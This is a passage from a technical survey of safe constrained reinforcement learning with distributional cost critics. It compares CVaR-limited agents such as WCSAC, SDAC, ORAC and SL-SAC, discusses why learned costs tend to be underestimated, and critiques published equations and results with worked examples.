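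They also tested the final policies on 100 episodes each. Three Lagrangian agents had median costs below 25, yet around half of their episodes were still unsafe. Most of CDMPO's episodes stayed within the limit. CDMPO's constraint can't explain this difference, because it also uses only the mean of the cost distribution. The penalty on unfamiliar actions is a more likely explanation, because a critic that overestimates costs keeps the average cost further below the limit.

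An experiment on the car task compared CDMPO with weaker versions of itself.

| Candidate actions | Penalty in cost critic | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 109 |
| 5 | No | 74 |
| 10 | No | 60 |
| 10 | Yes | 20 |

The penalty removed two thirds of the violations that remained after filtering. Going from one candidate to ten had cut violations by only 45%, less than a filter with a perfect critic could have achieved. If 30% of the policy's actions were dangerous, all ten candidates would be dangerous only about six times in a million. Either the critic often ranked the candidates wrongly, or the robot was already in a state where any candidate would lead to a violation.

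Zhang and colleagues don't define "violation" or report the variation between runs. They recorded results every 30,000 steps, or about 333 times per run, so the table may count the records in which the average episode broke the limit.

In another comparison, on one task and without the penalty or the filter, the agent earned more reward and had fewer violations with categorical critics than with ordinary ones. The researchers replaced the reward and cost critics together, so the gain may come from better reward estimates, better cost estimates or both. It may also come from the classification loss alone.

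CDMPO's printed equations contain two errors. The Bellman operators for reward and cost (equations 11 and 12) add an average, γE[Z(s′, π(s′))], to the immediate reward or cost. Taken literally, this removes the spread of future rewards and costs, which the standard distributional operator keeps.

The printed loss (equation 13) multiplies each target probability by the predicted one and adds up the products, without the logarithm or the minus sign. Minimising it would move all the predicted probability to the least likely atom, which is the one at 40 in the five-atom cost distribution. With the minus sign restored but no logarithm, the critic would put all the probability on the most likely atom, 0, and so predict no accidents. Both omissions are probably misprints, because Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as cross-entropy and built their program on Acme, which already included a categorical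 version of MPO.

The main text also omits the range of the cost grid and any conversion of the limit of 25 to a discounted value. If the agent compared a discounted prediction with 25, its other precautions must have kept the costs down.

### Categorical losses in world-model agents

Some newer safe agents use a world model, a learned simulator in which the agent can try out actions before taking them. Their cost critics output categorical distributions, but their training targets are single numbers instead of projected distributions.

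SafeDreamer computes its target from an imagined run of 15 steps. Working backwards from the end, it sets

G_t = c_t + γ[ (1 − ω)V(s_{t+1}) + ωG_{t+1} ],

where V is the critic's estimate of the average future cost and ω = 0.95. It then splits the logarithm of G between the two nearest atoms, as in the two-hot method from an earlier section. Huang and colleagues chose this approach because costs are rare and vary in size, which makes them hard to predict by ordinary regression. The target keeps some of the randomness of the imagined run, but V replaces the rest of the future with an average, so the learned probabilities don't give the tail of the cost return.

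The logarithm almost removes the need to choose a range. SafeDreamer transforms a cost x to ln(x + 1) and places its atoms between −20 and 20, which covers costs up to about 485 million. However, the agent computes its prediction by averaging the atoms before undoing the logarithm, which underestimates rare costs. If the targets are 0 nine times out of ten and 200 otherwise, the average logarithm is 0.1 × ln 201 = 0.53, which converts back to a cost of 0.70, although the true mean is 20. The error is small when the targets vary little. A designer could avoid it by spacing the atoms logarithmically but splitting targets between atoms and averaging in ordinary cost units.

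In one version of SafeDreamer, the planner checks the cost limit using only the world model's predicted costs. Huang and colleagues say they did this to avoid the critic's errors. They also found that the models' cost estimates could stay slightly above zero even in safe states, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan. A softmax critic whose grid starts at zero has the same problem, because softmax gives every atom some probability and so keeps the mean above zero. On a grid that ends at 100, for example, a probability of 0.001 on the top atom adds 0.1 to the mean.

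On five image-based tasks, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as an earlier world-model agent, with 94.3% less cost. On a car-racing task where each skid adds 1 to the cost, its average cost was 0.04, compared with 580 for an agent that ignored costs, and its reward was less than 2% lower. These comparisons are between entire agents, so we can't tell from them how much the categorical loss contributed.

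*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) also trains cost critics with cross-entropy on a logarithmic scale. The target is the single number c + γ_c Q_c(s′, a′), where a′ comes from the policy. The agent averages several cost critics, but for reward it takes the lower of two randomly chosen estimates. The cost limit is only 0.1, so a small error in the cost estimate could change whether a policy appears safe.

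The planner simulates the current policy and looks for plans with at least as much predicted reward and no more predicted cost. If the critic overestimates all costs by the same amount, the error cancels in this comparison, whereas it would remain if the planner compared predicted cost with a fixed limit instead.

### What two separate critics leave out

Separate critics learn how likely each reward total is and how likely each cost total is, but not which totals occur together. Consider two policies that earn the same rewards and incur the same costs in different combinations:

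| | Half of all runs | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Policy E | Reward 10, cost 50 | Reward 4, cost 0 |
| Policy F | Reward 10, cost 0 | Reward 4, cost 50 |

Separate reward and cost critics can't distinguish policy E from policy F. For both policies, the reward critic would predict 4 or 10 with equal probability, and the cost critic would predict 0 or 50. But if a run counts only when its cost is at most 25, policy E earns an average of 2 and policy F earns 5.

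Many constrained agents don't need the joint distribution of reward and cost. The Lagrangian depends only on average reward and average cost, and the CVaR of the cost depends only on the cost distribution. Separate critics are also enough for a penalty on costs above 25, if the agent subtracts the average penalty from the average reward. The joint distribution is needed when the value of the reward depends on the cost in the same run, or when the designer wants the probability of finishing a task safely.

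*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) extends C51 to joint distributions over several objectives. Its algorithm, MO-CDQN, gives each objective its own grid and assigns a probability to every combination of values. With reward and cost as the two objectives, a transition moves the pair (x, y) to (r + γx, c + γ_c y), and the agent splits the pair's probability among the neighbouring pairs on the grid. One natural way to split it is to multiply the shares from the two grids. If the moved pair lies 30% of the way between two reward atoms and 20% of the way between two cost atoms, the four neighbours receive fractions of 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06.

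The designer supplies a function u that scores a complete set of totals. For safe driving, u could equal the reward when the cost is at most 25 and fall steadily to zero as the cost rises to 30. To choose an action, the agent adds what it has already accumulated to every atom, applies u and averages the scores. After t steps, the agent should multiply the critic's atoms by γ^t before this addition, because the critic restarts discounting in each state, but the rule in the paper's main text omits this factor. MO-CDQN also stores one distribution per state and action, although the best later actions may depend on past totals. Lim and Malik's method has the same difficulty.

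Chouaki and colleagues state that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if γK < 1, where K is the most that u can change per unit of return. The inequality behind this claim fails for a single objective with u(z) = min(z, 1) and γ = 0.5, which give K = 1 and so meet the condition. Guaranteed returns of 1 and 3 both score 1. After a reward of −1, the two predicted returns become −0.5 and 0.5, and their scores differ by 1. The inequality requires these scores to be equal because the original scores were, so the convergence claim needs stronger assumptions than those stated.

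In a navigation task with three objectives, where u was their product, MO-CDQN had a median score of 10.1 over five runs, while two earlier algorithms scored about 0.6. In a mining task, only MO-CDQN reached the best policy, although the other two had twice as much training. Neither task had a safety limit, so the results don't show whether a joint critic makes an agent safer.

The size of the grid is the main obstacle. With 51 atoms each for reward and cost, the critic needs 2,601 outputs per action, and a second cost with 51 atoms raises this to 132,651. Chouaki and colleagues used between 5 and 21 atoms per objective, which would describe the tail of a cost distribution only coarsely. MO-CDQN also needs a fixed list of actions, so it can't directly control a robot's motors. MOCAC, an earlier actor-critic method with a categorical critic for several objectives, handles continuous actions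 but scored lower than MO-CDQN in these tests.

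## How can an agent limit the worst costs instead of the average cost?

An agent can guard against rare, expensive runs by limiting the CVaR of its cost return instead of the average. The task becomes

maximise J(π) subject to CVaR_α(Z_c) ≤ d.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary limit on average cost, and at α = 0.1 it limits the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a general version in which the designer can limit the average, the variance, the CVaR or the probability of reaching a bad state.

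### How the limit enters training

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC, adds a CVaR limit to soft actor-critic (SAC), an agent that gets a bonus for acting at random. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, give it a cost critic that predicts a distribution for each state and action. From this distribution, the agent computes Γ(s, a), the CVaR at level α. The actor then minimises the average over stored states of

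β log π(a | s) − Q(s, a) + λΓ(s, a),

where β sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The multiplier follows the usual rule with Γ in place of the average cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average Γ − d)).

Suppose α = 0.1 and the limit is 25. Policies A and B from the first section both have an average cost of 20, but Γ is 20 for A and 200 for B, so λ falls under A and rises under B. At λ = 0.1, B's penalty is 18 larger than A's, so the agent prefers B only if B earns at least 18 more reward.

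Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if Γ stays below d in every state it visits, but this update adjusts the multiplier λ using only the average of Γ over stored states. Suppose the limit is 25, and half of those states have a CVaR of 0 while the other half have a CVaR of 40. The average is 20, so λ falls even though half the states exceed the limit. WCSAC also converts its limit to discounted units with a formula that holds for averages but not for CVaR.

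Γ also covers only future costs, so the agent acts the same whether the robot has used most of its allowance or none of it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method that accounts for past costs with backward value functions, which estimate the cost accumulated on the way to a state. The paper reports that this method kept to its limits in several environments but gave up a lot of reward.

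### Estimating the tail from a mean and a standard deviation

The first version of WCSAC treats the cost return as Gaussian, which gives a simple formula for its CVaR:

Γ = mean + k_α × standard deviation, with k_α = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The factor k_α is 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. A state with a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 therefore has an estimated CVaR of 23 at level 0.5 and 32.5 at level 0.1. With a cost limit of 25, the state satisfies the constraint at level 0.5 but not at level 0.1.

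One network learns the mean and another learns the variance, using the recursion for squared returns from an earlier section. The target for the variance after a cost c is

(c + γQ′)² − Q² + γ²V′,

where Q′ and V′ are the predicted mean and variance in the next state. The agent trains the second network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the square root of this target.

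Taking the square root makes the learned standard deviation wrong when the agent learns from single transitions. In the last step of policy B, the cost is 200 with probability 0.1 and the mean is 20. The variance target is 39,600 after an accident and −400 otherwise. These targets average 3,600, the correct variance, but the agent has to take the square root before it averages. If it replaces negative targets with zero, it learns a standard deviation of about 20 instead of 60. Its CVaR estimate at level 0.1 is then 55. A Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation would give 125, and the true value is 200. The agent can also overestimate the standard deviation. If the final cost is 99 or 101 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 1, but the agent would learn 7.1.

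Yang and colleagues tested the Gaussian version in StaticEnv, a simulated course with one goal and one hazard. Each step in the hazard costs 1, and the cost limit was 15. They trained each agent for 3 million steps with three random seeds. The table shows averages over 300 test runs. "SAC-Lagrangian" is SAC with an ordinary limit on average cost.

| Agent | Reward | Average cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 |
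|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

Each WCSAC agent met its own limit. SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on average cost, but the worst tenth of its runs had an average cost of 141.8. Reward fell as α did, but the drop was small compared with the gap between these agents and random actions, which earned −20.1. The result for α = 0.9 is harder to explain, because that agent's constraint is almost the same as a limit on the average. It should have resembled SAC-Lagrangian, yet its average cost was less than a third as high and it earned more reward. Chance may account for some of this, since there were only three seeds.

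### Learning the tail from quantiles

The second version of WCSAC replaces the Gaussian with an implicit quantile network, described earlier. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compares the two critics on a toy problem in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. More risk brings more information, which is the reward, and leaves more traces, which are the cost. In one variant every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, spies who gain too little information retire after five missions, so the costs form two separate groups. The cost limits are 25 and 15 respectively.

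With Gaussian costs, both agents met the limit at every α, and the quantile agent came closer to it. With two groups of costs, the quantile agent was safe at every α, although it grew more cautious than necessary as α fell. The Gaussian agent was safe only when α was about 0.7 or higher.

Yang and colleagues blame the Gaussian approximation, but a Gaussian shape alone should have made the agent too cautious. Even a spy who takes no risk passes the five-mission test 77.5% of the time, so most spies carry on. Suppose one in ten retires early and the others complete 100 missions at an average cost of *a* per mission. The true CVaR at level 0.1 is about 105*a*, while a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation overestimates it at about 141*a*. The critic therefore probably learned the wrong mean or standard deviation.

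The larger tests used two Safety Gym tasks, each with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a goal past several hazards. In CarButton, a simulated car must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles.

| Agent | PointGoal: reward | Average cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CarButton: reward | Average cost | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
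| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile agents met their limits, but most of the improvement appears at α = 1, where neither agent uses the tail. There, changing only the critic cut the average cost from 40.4 to 23.4 in PointGoal and from 65.0 to 24.0 in CarButton. Yang and colleagues report that the Gaussian agents' multipliers settled at low values while their costs were still far above the limit, so those critics must have underestimated the costs. At α = 1 the standard deviation drops out of the formula, so the predicted mean itself was too low.

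Safety also reduced the reward. The quantile agent with α = 0.5 earned 3% of the unconstrained reward in CarButton, so it barely did the task. On StaticEnv, with a limit of 8, the Gaussian agent met the CVaR limit at level 0.5 and earned a reward of 0.66, compared with 0.40 for the quantile agent.

McCarthy and colleagues couldn't reproduce the quantile agent's safety. With a limit of 10 on the CVaR at level 0.5, the agent's CVaR reached 14.3 on one task and 25.8 on another, over five seeds. They then switched to the trial-threshold formula from the first section, which is easier to optimise, and adjusted the threshold with a separate learning process. This lowered the CVaR to 9.0 on the first task and 13.0 on the second, while the reward fell from 34.9 to 33.9 and from 16.2 to 14.6, respectively.

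### The average of many tails is not the tail of the whole

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) found in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* that lowering α from 1 to 0.25 hardly changed WCSAC's costs. They attribute this to WCSAC's constraint, which averages the risks of separate states instead of measuring the risk of the overall cost.

Their own agent, the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), applies the same formula, mean plus k_α times the standard deviation, to all episodes together. A quantile critic estimates the average cost and the average squared cost for each starting state. SDAC averages both over the starting states before computing the standard deviation. In the previous section's example, half of all episodes start in a state that always leads to a cost of 0, and half in a state that always leads to a cost of 200. Averaging the separate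 CVaRs at level 0.5 gave 100. SDAC computes a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, so its estimate is 180, much closer to the true value of 200.

The formula isn't a coherent risk measure, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It can penalise a policy for having lower costs. A policy whose cost is always 10 scores 10. If the cost drops to 0 in one run in ten, the mean falls to 9 but the standard deviation rises to 3, and the score at α = 0.1 rises to 14.3.

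SDAC also trains the critic on a mix of targets of every length. A one-step target depends heavily on the critic's own predictions, which may be wrong, while a long target depends on more random events. With a decay rate of 0.5, the one-step target has a weight of 1/2, the two-step target 1/4, the three-step target 1/8 and so on. The agent also adjusts each weight for how likely the current policy is to repeat the stored actions. In PointGoal, a higher decay rate reduced violations but lowered the reward.

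SDAC handles several limits at once without Lagrange multipliers. At each update, it looks for the best policy that meets every limit and lies within a small distance of the current policy, called the trust region. If there is none, it solves for the smallest change that should reduce every cost that exceeds its limit and keep the others within theirs. Kim and colleagues prove that this reaches a safe policy in a finite number of updates if the constraints are convex in the policy's weights, a condition that neural-network policies rarely satisfy.

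SDAC was tested on four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds, against WCSAC and three other constrained agents. At α = 0.25, it met the limit on all four tasks and averaged 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best agent. SDAC earned the highest reward on two tasks and WCSAC on the other two. In the car-button task, SDAC exceeded the limit on average cost at α = 1 but met it at α = 0.25. The stricter setting may simply have provided a margin for the critic's errors.

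The other tests involved two four-legged robots and a two-legged one, each with separate limits on body angle, height and the timing of its footsteps. The next best agent needed 1.93 times as many training steps as SDAC to satisfy all three limits. These runs used α = 1, so they test how well SDAC handles several limits but not how well it controls the worst costs.

### When caution stops exploration

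A cautious agent may never discover the safe way to do a task. McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard in advance. The long route always costs 4. The CVaR of the cost at level 0.05 must not exceed 5, so the agent should take the long route.

WCSAC learned the long route in six of ten training runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, but in only three of ten when it appeared 10% of the time. The researchers believe the agent overestimated the cost of the long route, so it explored too little to correct the estimate and often reached neither solution.

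ORAC is WCSAC with a separate policy for exploration. It trains several critics and uses their disagreement to measure how uncertain its estimates are. For exploration only, it raises the estimated reward by a multiple of the disagreement and lowers each cost quantile in the same way. It then shifts its usual action in the direction that improves these optimistic estimates. If five critics' estimates of an action's CVaR average 8, with a standard deviation of 3, the optimistic estimate might be 5.

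ORAC also adjusts the weight on cost while it explores:

exploration weight = max(0, λ − (d − optimistic CVaR)).

With λ = 6, a limit of 10 and an optimistic CVaR of 5, the weight falls from 6 to 1. The rule subtracts a cost from a weight, so its effect depends on the units of cost. If the designer measured costs in units ten times smaller, the gap between the limit and the CVaR estimate would grow from 5 to 50, even though λ should shrink to a tenth of its value.

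ORAC found the long route in all ten runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time and in eight of ten when it appeared 10% of the time. The results are less clear on two larger Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, where McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps with ten seeds. Both WCSAC and ORAC used the threshold formula.

| Agent | PointGoal1: reward | CVaR at its own α | PointButton1: reward | CVaR at its own α |
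|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.4 ± 2.8 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

ORAC met the limit in three of the four comparisons and WCSAC in one, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's reward in the last row significantly higher (11.2 against 10.1), although the difference is much smaller than either spread.

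Another experiment simulated a building in which random power cuts interrupt the heating and cooling. The reward penalises demand on the electricity grid, and the cost measures uncomfortable temperatures, with a limit of 720 on the CVaR at level 0.05. WCSAC had a reward of −1,418 and a CVaR of 700, while ORAC had a reward of −1,299 and a CVaR of 703. Both met the limit, but ORAC's penalty was about 8% smaller.

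### Setting the penalty from finished episodes

If a cost critic underestimates the tail, the multiplier λ will be too low. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) avoids this by updating λ with the CVaR of the actual costs of recent episodes. If half of those episodes cost 10 and half cost 40, the average is 25 but the CVaR at level 0.5 is 40. With a limit of 25, λ rises, whereas an update based on the average would leave it unchanged. Because the costs are episode totals, the limit doesn't need to be converted to discounted units.

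This protects the penalty weight λ from the critic's errors, but the actor still relies on the critic to learn which actions are dangerous. If the critic predicts no cost for any action, increasing λ has no effect. The estimate also becomes noisy when α is small, because it uses few episodes (only two out of 20 when α = 0.1).

The SL-SAC agent has the same kind of quantile cost critic as WCSAC. It adds three pairs of reward critics and trains them with Langevin noise, small random changes added to each update. The noise should keep the critics different and help them escape solutions that generalise poorly.

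Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, α = 0.5 and five seeds. Six tasks penalise a simulated body for moving too fast, and four involve navigation. They compared SL-SAC with WCSAC and four agents that limit the average cost. They claim that SL-SAC had the lowest cost on seven of the ten tasks, and their results support this if a tie counts. SL-SAC alone had the lowest cost on six tasks, and it tied with WCSAC at zero on the half-cheetah task.

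The claim that it cut costs by 19–63% on the speed tasks fits four of the six. Compared with the next lowest cost, the reductions were:

| Task | Next lowest cost | SL-SAC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 15.40 ± 38.18 | 12.53 ± 23.38 | 19% |
| Ant | 4.58 ± 1.91 | 3.57 ± 0.45 | 22% |
| Swimmer | 5.78 ± 1.07 | 2.40 ± 7.00 | 58% |
| Walker | 13.89 ± 2.04 | 5.10 ± 6.72 | 63% |

On the humanoid task the cost fell from 0.16 to zero, and the tie was on the sixth task. If the ± figures are standard errors, as the paper says, none of the four differences is larger than 1.3 times its own standard error, so they could easily be due to chance.

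Once an agent is within its cost limit, the aim is to earn more reward, not to lower the cost further. Among the agents that kept their average cost below 25, SL-SAC earned the highest reward on four of the ten tasks. But in PointGoal it earned 11.0, while an agent with a limit on its average cost earned 16.4 at almost the same cost.

SL-SAC outperformed WCSAC. On the humanoid task, for instance, it earned a reward of 5,184, compared with 2,995 for WCSAC. Both agents learn the cost distribution in the same way and use the same α, so the gap must come from the reward critics, the noisy optimiser, the new multiplier rule or some combination. Replacing the noisy optimiser with a standard one lowered the reward and made costs more variable, while a version with a single pair of reward critics still performed well. Keswani and colleagues didn't test the multiplier rule separately.

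Lowering α reduced the average cost with little loss of reward, while the agent at α = 1 often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. This is the best evidence in the paper that the tail constraint itself has an effect. The main results report only average costs, so they don't directly show what happened in the tail. For costs that are never negative, the CVaR at level 0.5 is at most twice the average. This bound guarantees that SL-SAC met its CVaR limit on seven tasks, but doesn't settle whether it did on the other three.

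### Would a lower limit on the average do as well?

A designer could also make an agent safer by keeping the limit on average cost and lowering it from d. If costs are never negative, CVaR at level α is at most the average cost divided by α, so keeping the average at or below αd guarantees a CVaR of at most d. To justify its added complexity, a CVaR agent should earn more reward than an average-cost agent whose limit has been lowered to give the same tail cost.

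None of these five papers includes that comparison in its main experiments. They use the same d for both kinds of agent, which gives the CVaR agent a stricter task. Their results still show whether the CVaR limit reduced the tail more than the average. In the table, each arrow points from the agent with an average limit to WCSAC with a CVaR limit. The first three rows are from Yang and colleagues' quantile agents, and the others are from McCarthy and colleagues. The CVaR level is 0.5, except for the building, where it is 0.05.

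| Task | Reward | Average cost | CVaR | CVaR ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 0.46 → 0.40 | 7.8 → 5.1 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 1.23 → 1.41 |
| PointGoal | 15.5 → 9.2 | 23.4 → 20.8 | 28.7 → 22.6 | 1.23 → 1.09 |
| CarButton | 1.4 → 0.6 | 24.0 → 16.0 | 32.3 → 20.1 | 1.35 → 1.26 |
| PointGoal1 | 35.1 → 33.8 | 15.5 → 5.0 | 25.4 → 8.7 | 1.64 → 1.74 |
| PointButton1 | 14.6 → 14.2 | 19.7 → 6.7 | 29.4 → 11.9 | 1.49 → 1.78 |
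| Building | −606 → −1,418 | 773 → 623 | 861 → 700 | 1.11 → 1.12 |

The CVaR fell in all six tasks, but it fell by a larger proportion than the average cost in only two. In the building, both fell by 19%, as they might have under a lower limit on the average cost. The ratio of CVaR to average cost isn't a perfect test, since costs from occasional accidents become more uneven as accidents become rarer. Even so, these results don't show that the CVaR limit achieved anything a lower d couldn't.

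The StaticEnv results from 2021 are even closer to what a lower limit on average cost would give. Nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of runs under both agents. The average cost of those runs was 9.9 times the overall average for SAC-Lagrangian, and the ratio was about the same for WCSAC at α = 0.1. Because this ratio can't exceed 10, an average limit of 1.5 would have guaranteed a CVaR of at most 15, and WCSAC's average cost was already 1.4.

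Keswani and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the CVaR limit. If δ is the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles, a CVaR limit of d keeps the true CVaR below d + δ/√α, whereas an average-cost limit of d only keeps it below (d + δ)/α. With d = 25, α = 0.5 and δ = 2, the bounds are 27.8 and 54. But this comparison also uses the same d for both limits. Lowering the average-cost limit to αd changes the second bound to d + δ/α, which is 29. The CVaR limit's remaining advantage is small at α = 0.5, though it grows as α falls.

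An agent in the maze needs a CVaR limit when the guard appears 10% of the time. The short route then costs 3.8 on average, and the long route costs 4. The short route also earns more reward, so an agent that limits only its average cost has no reason to take the long one, whatever the limit. With an average limit of αd, which is 0.25 here, the agent could comply only by staying away from the goal in more than nine runs out of ten. With the CVaR limit, it can take the long route every time.

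## Why are learned costs often too low, and what corrects them?

A cost limit works only if the agent's cost predictions are roughly right. Those of WCSAC's Gaussian critics were not, and their penalty weights stayed low while the real costs ran far above the limit. Researchers have measured this tendency to predict too little cost, called underestimation bias, in several kinds of constrained agent. It arises partly because an agent that looks for low predicted cost tends to choose the actions whose costs the critic underestimates most.

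### How a preference for low cost selects errors

Suppose several actions all have a true cost of 20, and the critic estimates each at either 15 or 25 with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average. But an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate will choose one estimated at 15 whenever there is one, so the estimate for the chosen action is too low on average.

| Number of actions | Average estimate for the chosen action | True cost |
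|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 16.25 | 20 |
| 5 | 15.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 20 |

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the underestimation of costs as the reverse of a familiar problem with rewards, where agents choose actions whose returns they overestimate. Part of its argument assumes a target that uses the next action with the lowest estimated cost. Constrained agents rarely build targets this way, but an actor that learns to raise Q − λC also favours actions with low estimated costs.

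The size of the effect depends on the penalty weight λ. Suppose ten actions have the same true reward and cost, and the critics' estimates of both have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. At λ = 0, the agent ignores cost, so its cost estimate for the chosen action is right on average. At λ = 1, the estimate is too low by 5.4 on average, and for very large λ it is too low by 7.7. The bias is therefore largest when cost is penalized most heavily. The bias also weakens the penalty, because λ falls when the predicted cost drops below the limit.

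Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. If selection lowers every next-state estimate by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the prediction settles 0.99 below the true cost. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.5, so this error is large. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe the same accumulation in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They found that soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier severely underestimated costs and often exceeded its cost limits.

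Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They tested CPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, and an agent that adjusts λ with a controller. In both, the critic underestimated costs throughout training on several tasks. Early predictions may also be too low even without selection, because a new network usually predicts values near zero, while an untrained policy may incur high costs.

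### Rare accidents and old data

Rare accidents make the problem worse. Suppose each of ten actions causes an accident 1% of the time, and the agent has tried each one 100 times. Any given action has a 37% chance of having caused no accidents, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten has caused none. An agent that relies on these records will switch to an action with no recorded accidents and, on average, use it another 100 times before an accident corrects the estimate. Underestimates are therefore corrected mainly by accidents. If the agent overestimates an action's cost, it avoids the action and may never discover the mistake.

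A neural network is also trained on few accidents. If one stored transition in 1,000 has a cost, 77% of random batches of 256 transitions contain no cost. In most updates, the critic then learns about costs only from its own predictions for later states.

Learned costs can also be too low when an agent is off-policy, meaning that it learns from stored transitions. A stored transition records the result of an old policy's action, but the target uses the current policy's action in the next state. If the agent has never tried that action there, the critic has to estimate its cost from similar cases, and the actor favours actions whose costs are underestimated. An on-policy agent, which learns only from fresh data, tries its new actions straight away and can correct the estimates sooner.

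Wu and colleagues train the actor on an upper confidence bound of the cost instead of the plain estimate. The bound adds a margin that grows with the critic's uncertainty, so an action with a low but uncertain cost estimate no longer looks safe merely because the estimate is low. CDMPO's penalty on unfamiliar actions has a similar purpose.

### Remembering where the danger was

MICE, the agent that Gao and colleagues propose, raises predicted costs near places where it has already met danger. It keeps a memory of states that had a positive cost, each compressed to a short list of numbers. For a new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra cost:

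c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ),

where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ = 0.001. Ten stored states at distance 0 give an extra cost of 3.16, and ten at distance 0.1 give 0.95. After normalising c_I, the agent trains its critic on c + βc_I instead of c.

The weight β rises when the critic predicts less than the observed discounted cost and falls when it predicts more. The formula also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, so the extra cost fades and the predictions can converge to the true costs. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.007 by the 500th update, so an agent that followed the formula literally could barely correct a bias that appeared later in training.

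Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with six seeds each. It predicted costs much more accurately than the agents it was compared with, and it violated the limit less often. When they replaced the memory with a fixed addition to every predicted cost, the reward fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. A fixed addition can raise λ, but it doesn't help the agent tell a dangerous action from a safe one.

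### COX-Q: several critics and bounded exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) combines several quantile critics with a limit on how far the agent explores. The agent, COX-Q, has five critics for reward and five for cost, each with 25 or 32 quantiles. It pools the quantiles of all five cost critics to build one target. Pooling averages out some of the critics' errors, so the actor has fewer low estimates to exploit.

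COX-Q can also drop the lowest pooled cost quantiles, just as truncated quantile critics drop the highest reward quantiles. When costs are rare, the critic can greatly overestimate them if the dropped quantiles represent real outcomes. If the agent drops the lowest 4% of pooled values from every target, for example 5 out of 125, the critic's estimate of a 10% accident risk rises to 10.4% one step earlier, 10.9% two steps earlier and so on. With enough quantiles to represent these probabilities, the critic would treat the accident as certain 57 safe steps beforehand.

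Li and colleagues used cost truncation only in their speed-limit tasks, not in navigation or driving. For navigation, they warn that dropping too many values can suppress learning because rewards and costs are sparse. The navigation agent instead trained its actor and multiplier on an upper bound for the CVaR of the cost.

Like ORAC, COX-Q uses disagreement between its critics to measure the agent's uncertainty. During exploration, it lowers each cost quantile by three standard deviations of the five critics' predictions and raises uncertain reward estimates in a similar way. The agent therefore favors actions it knows little about.

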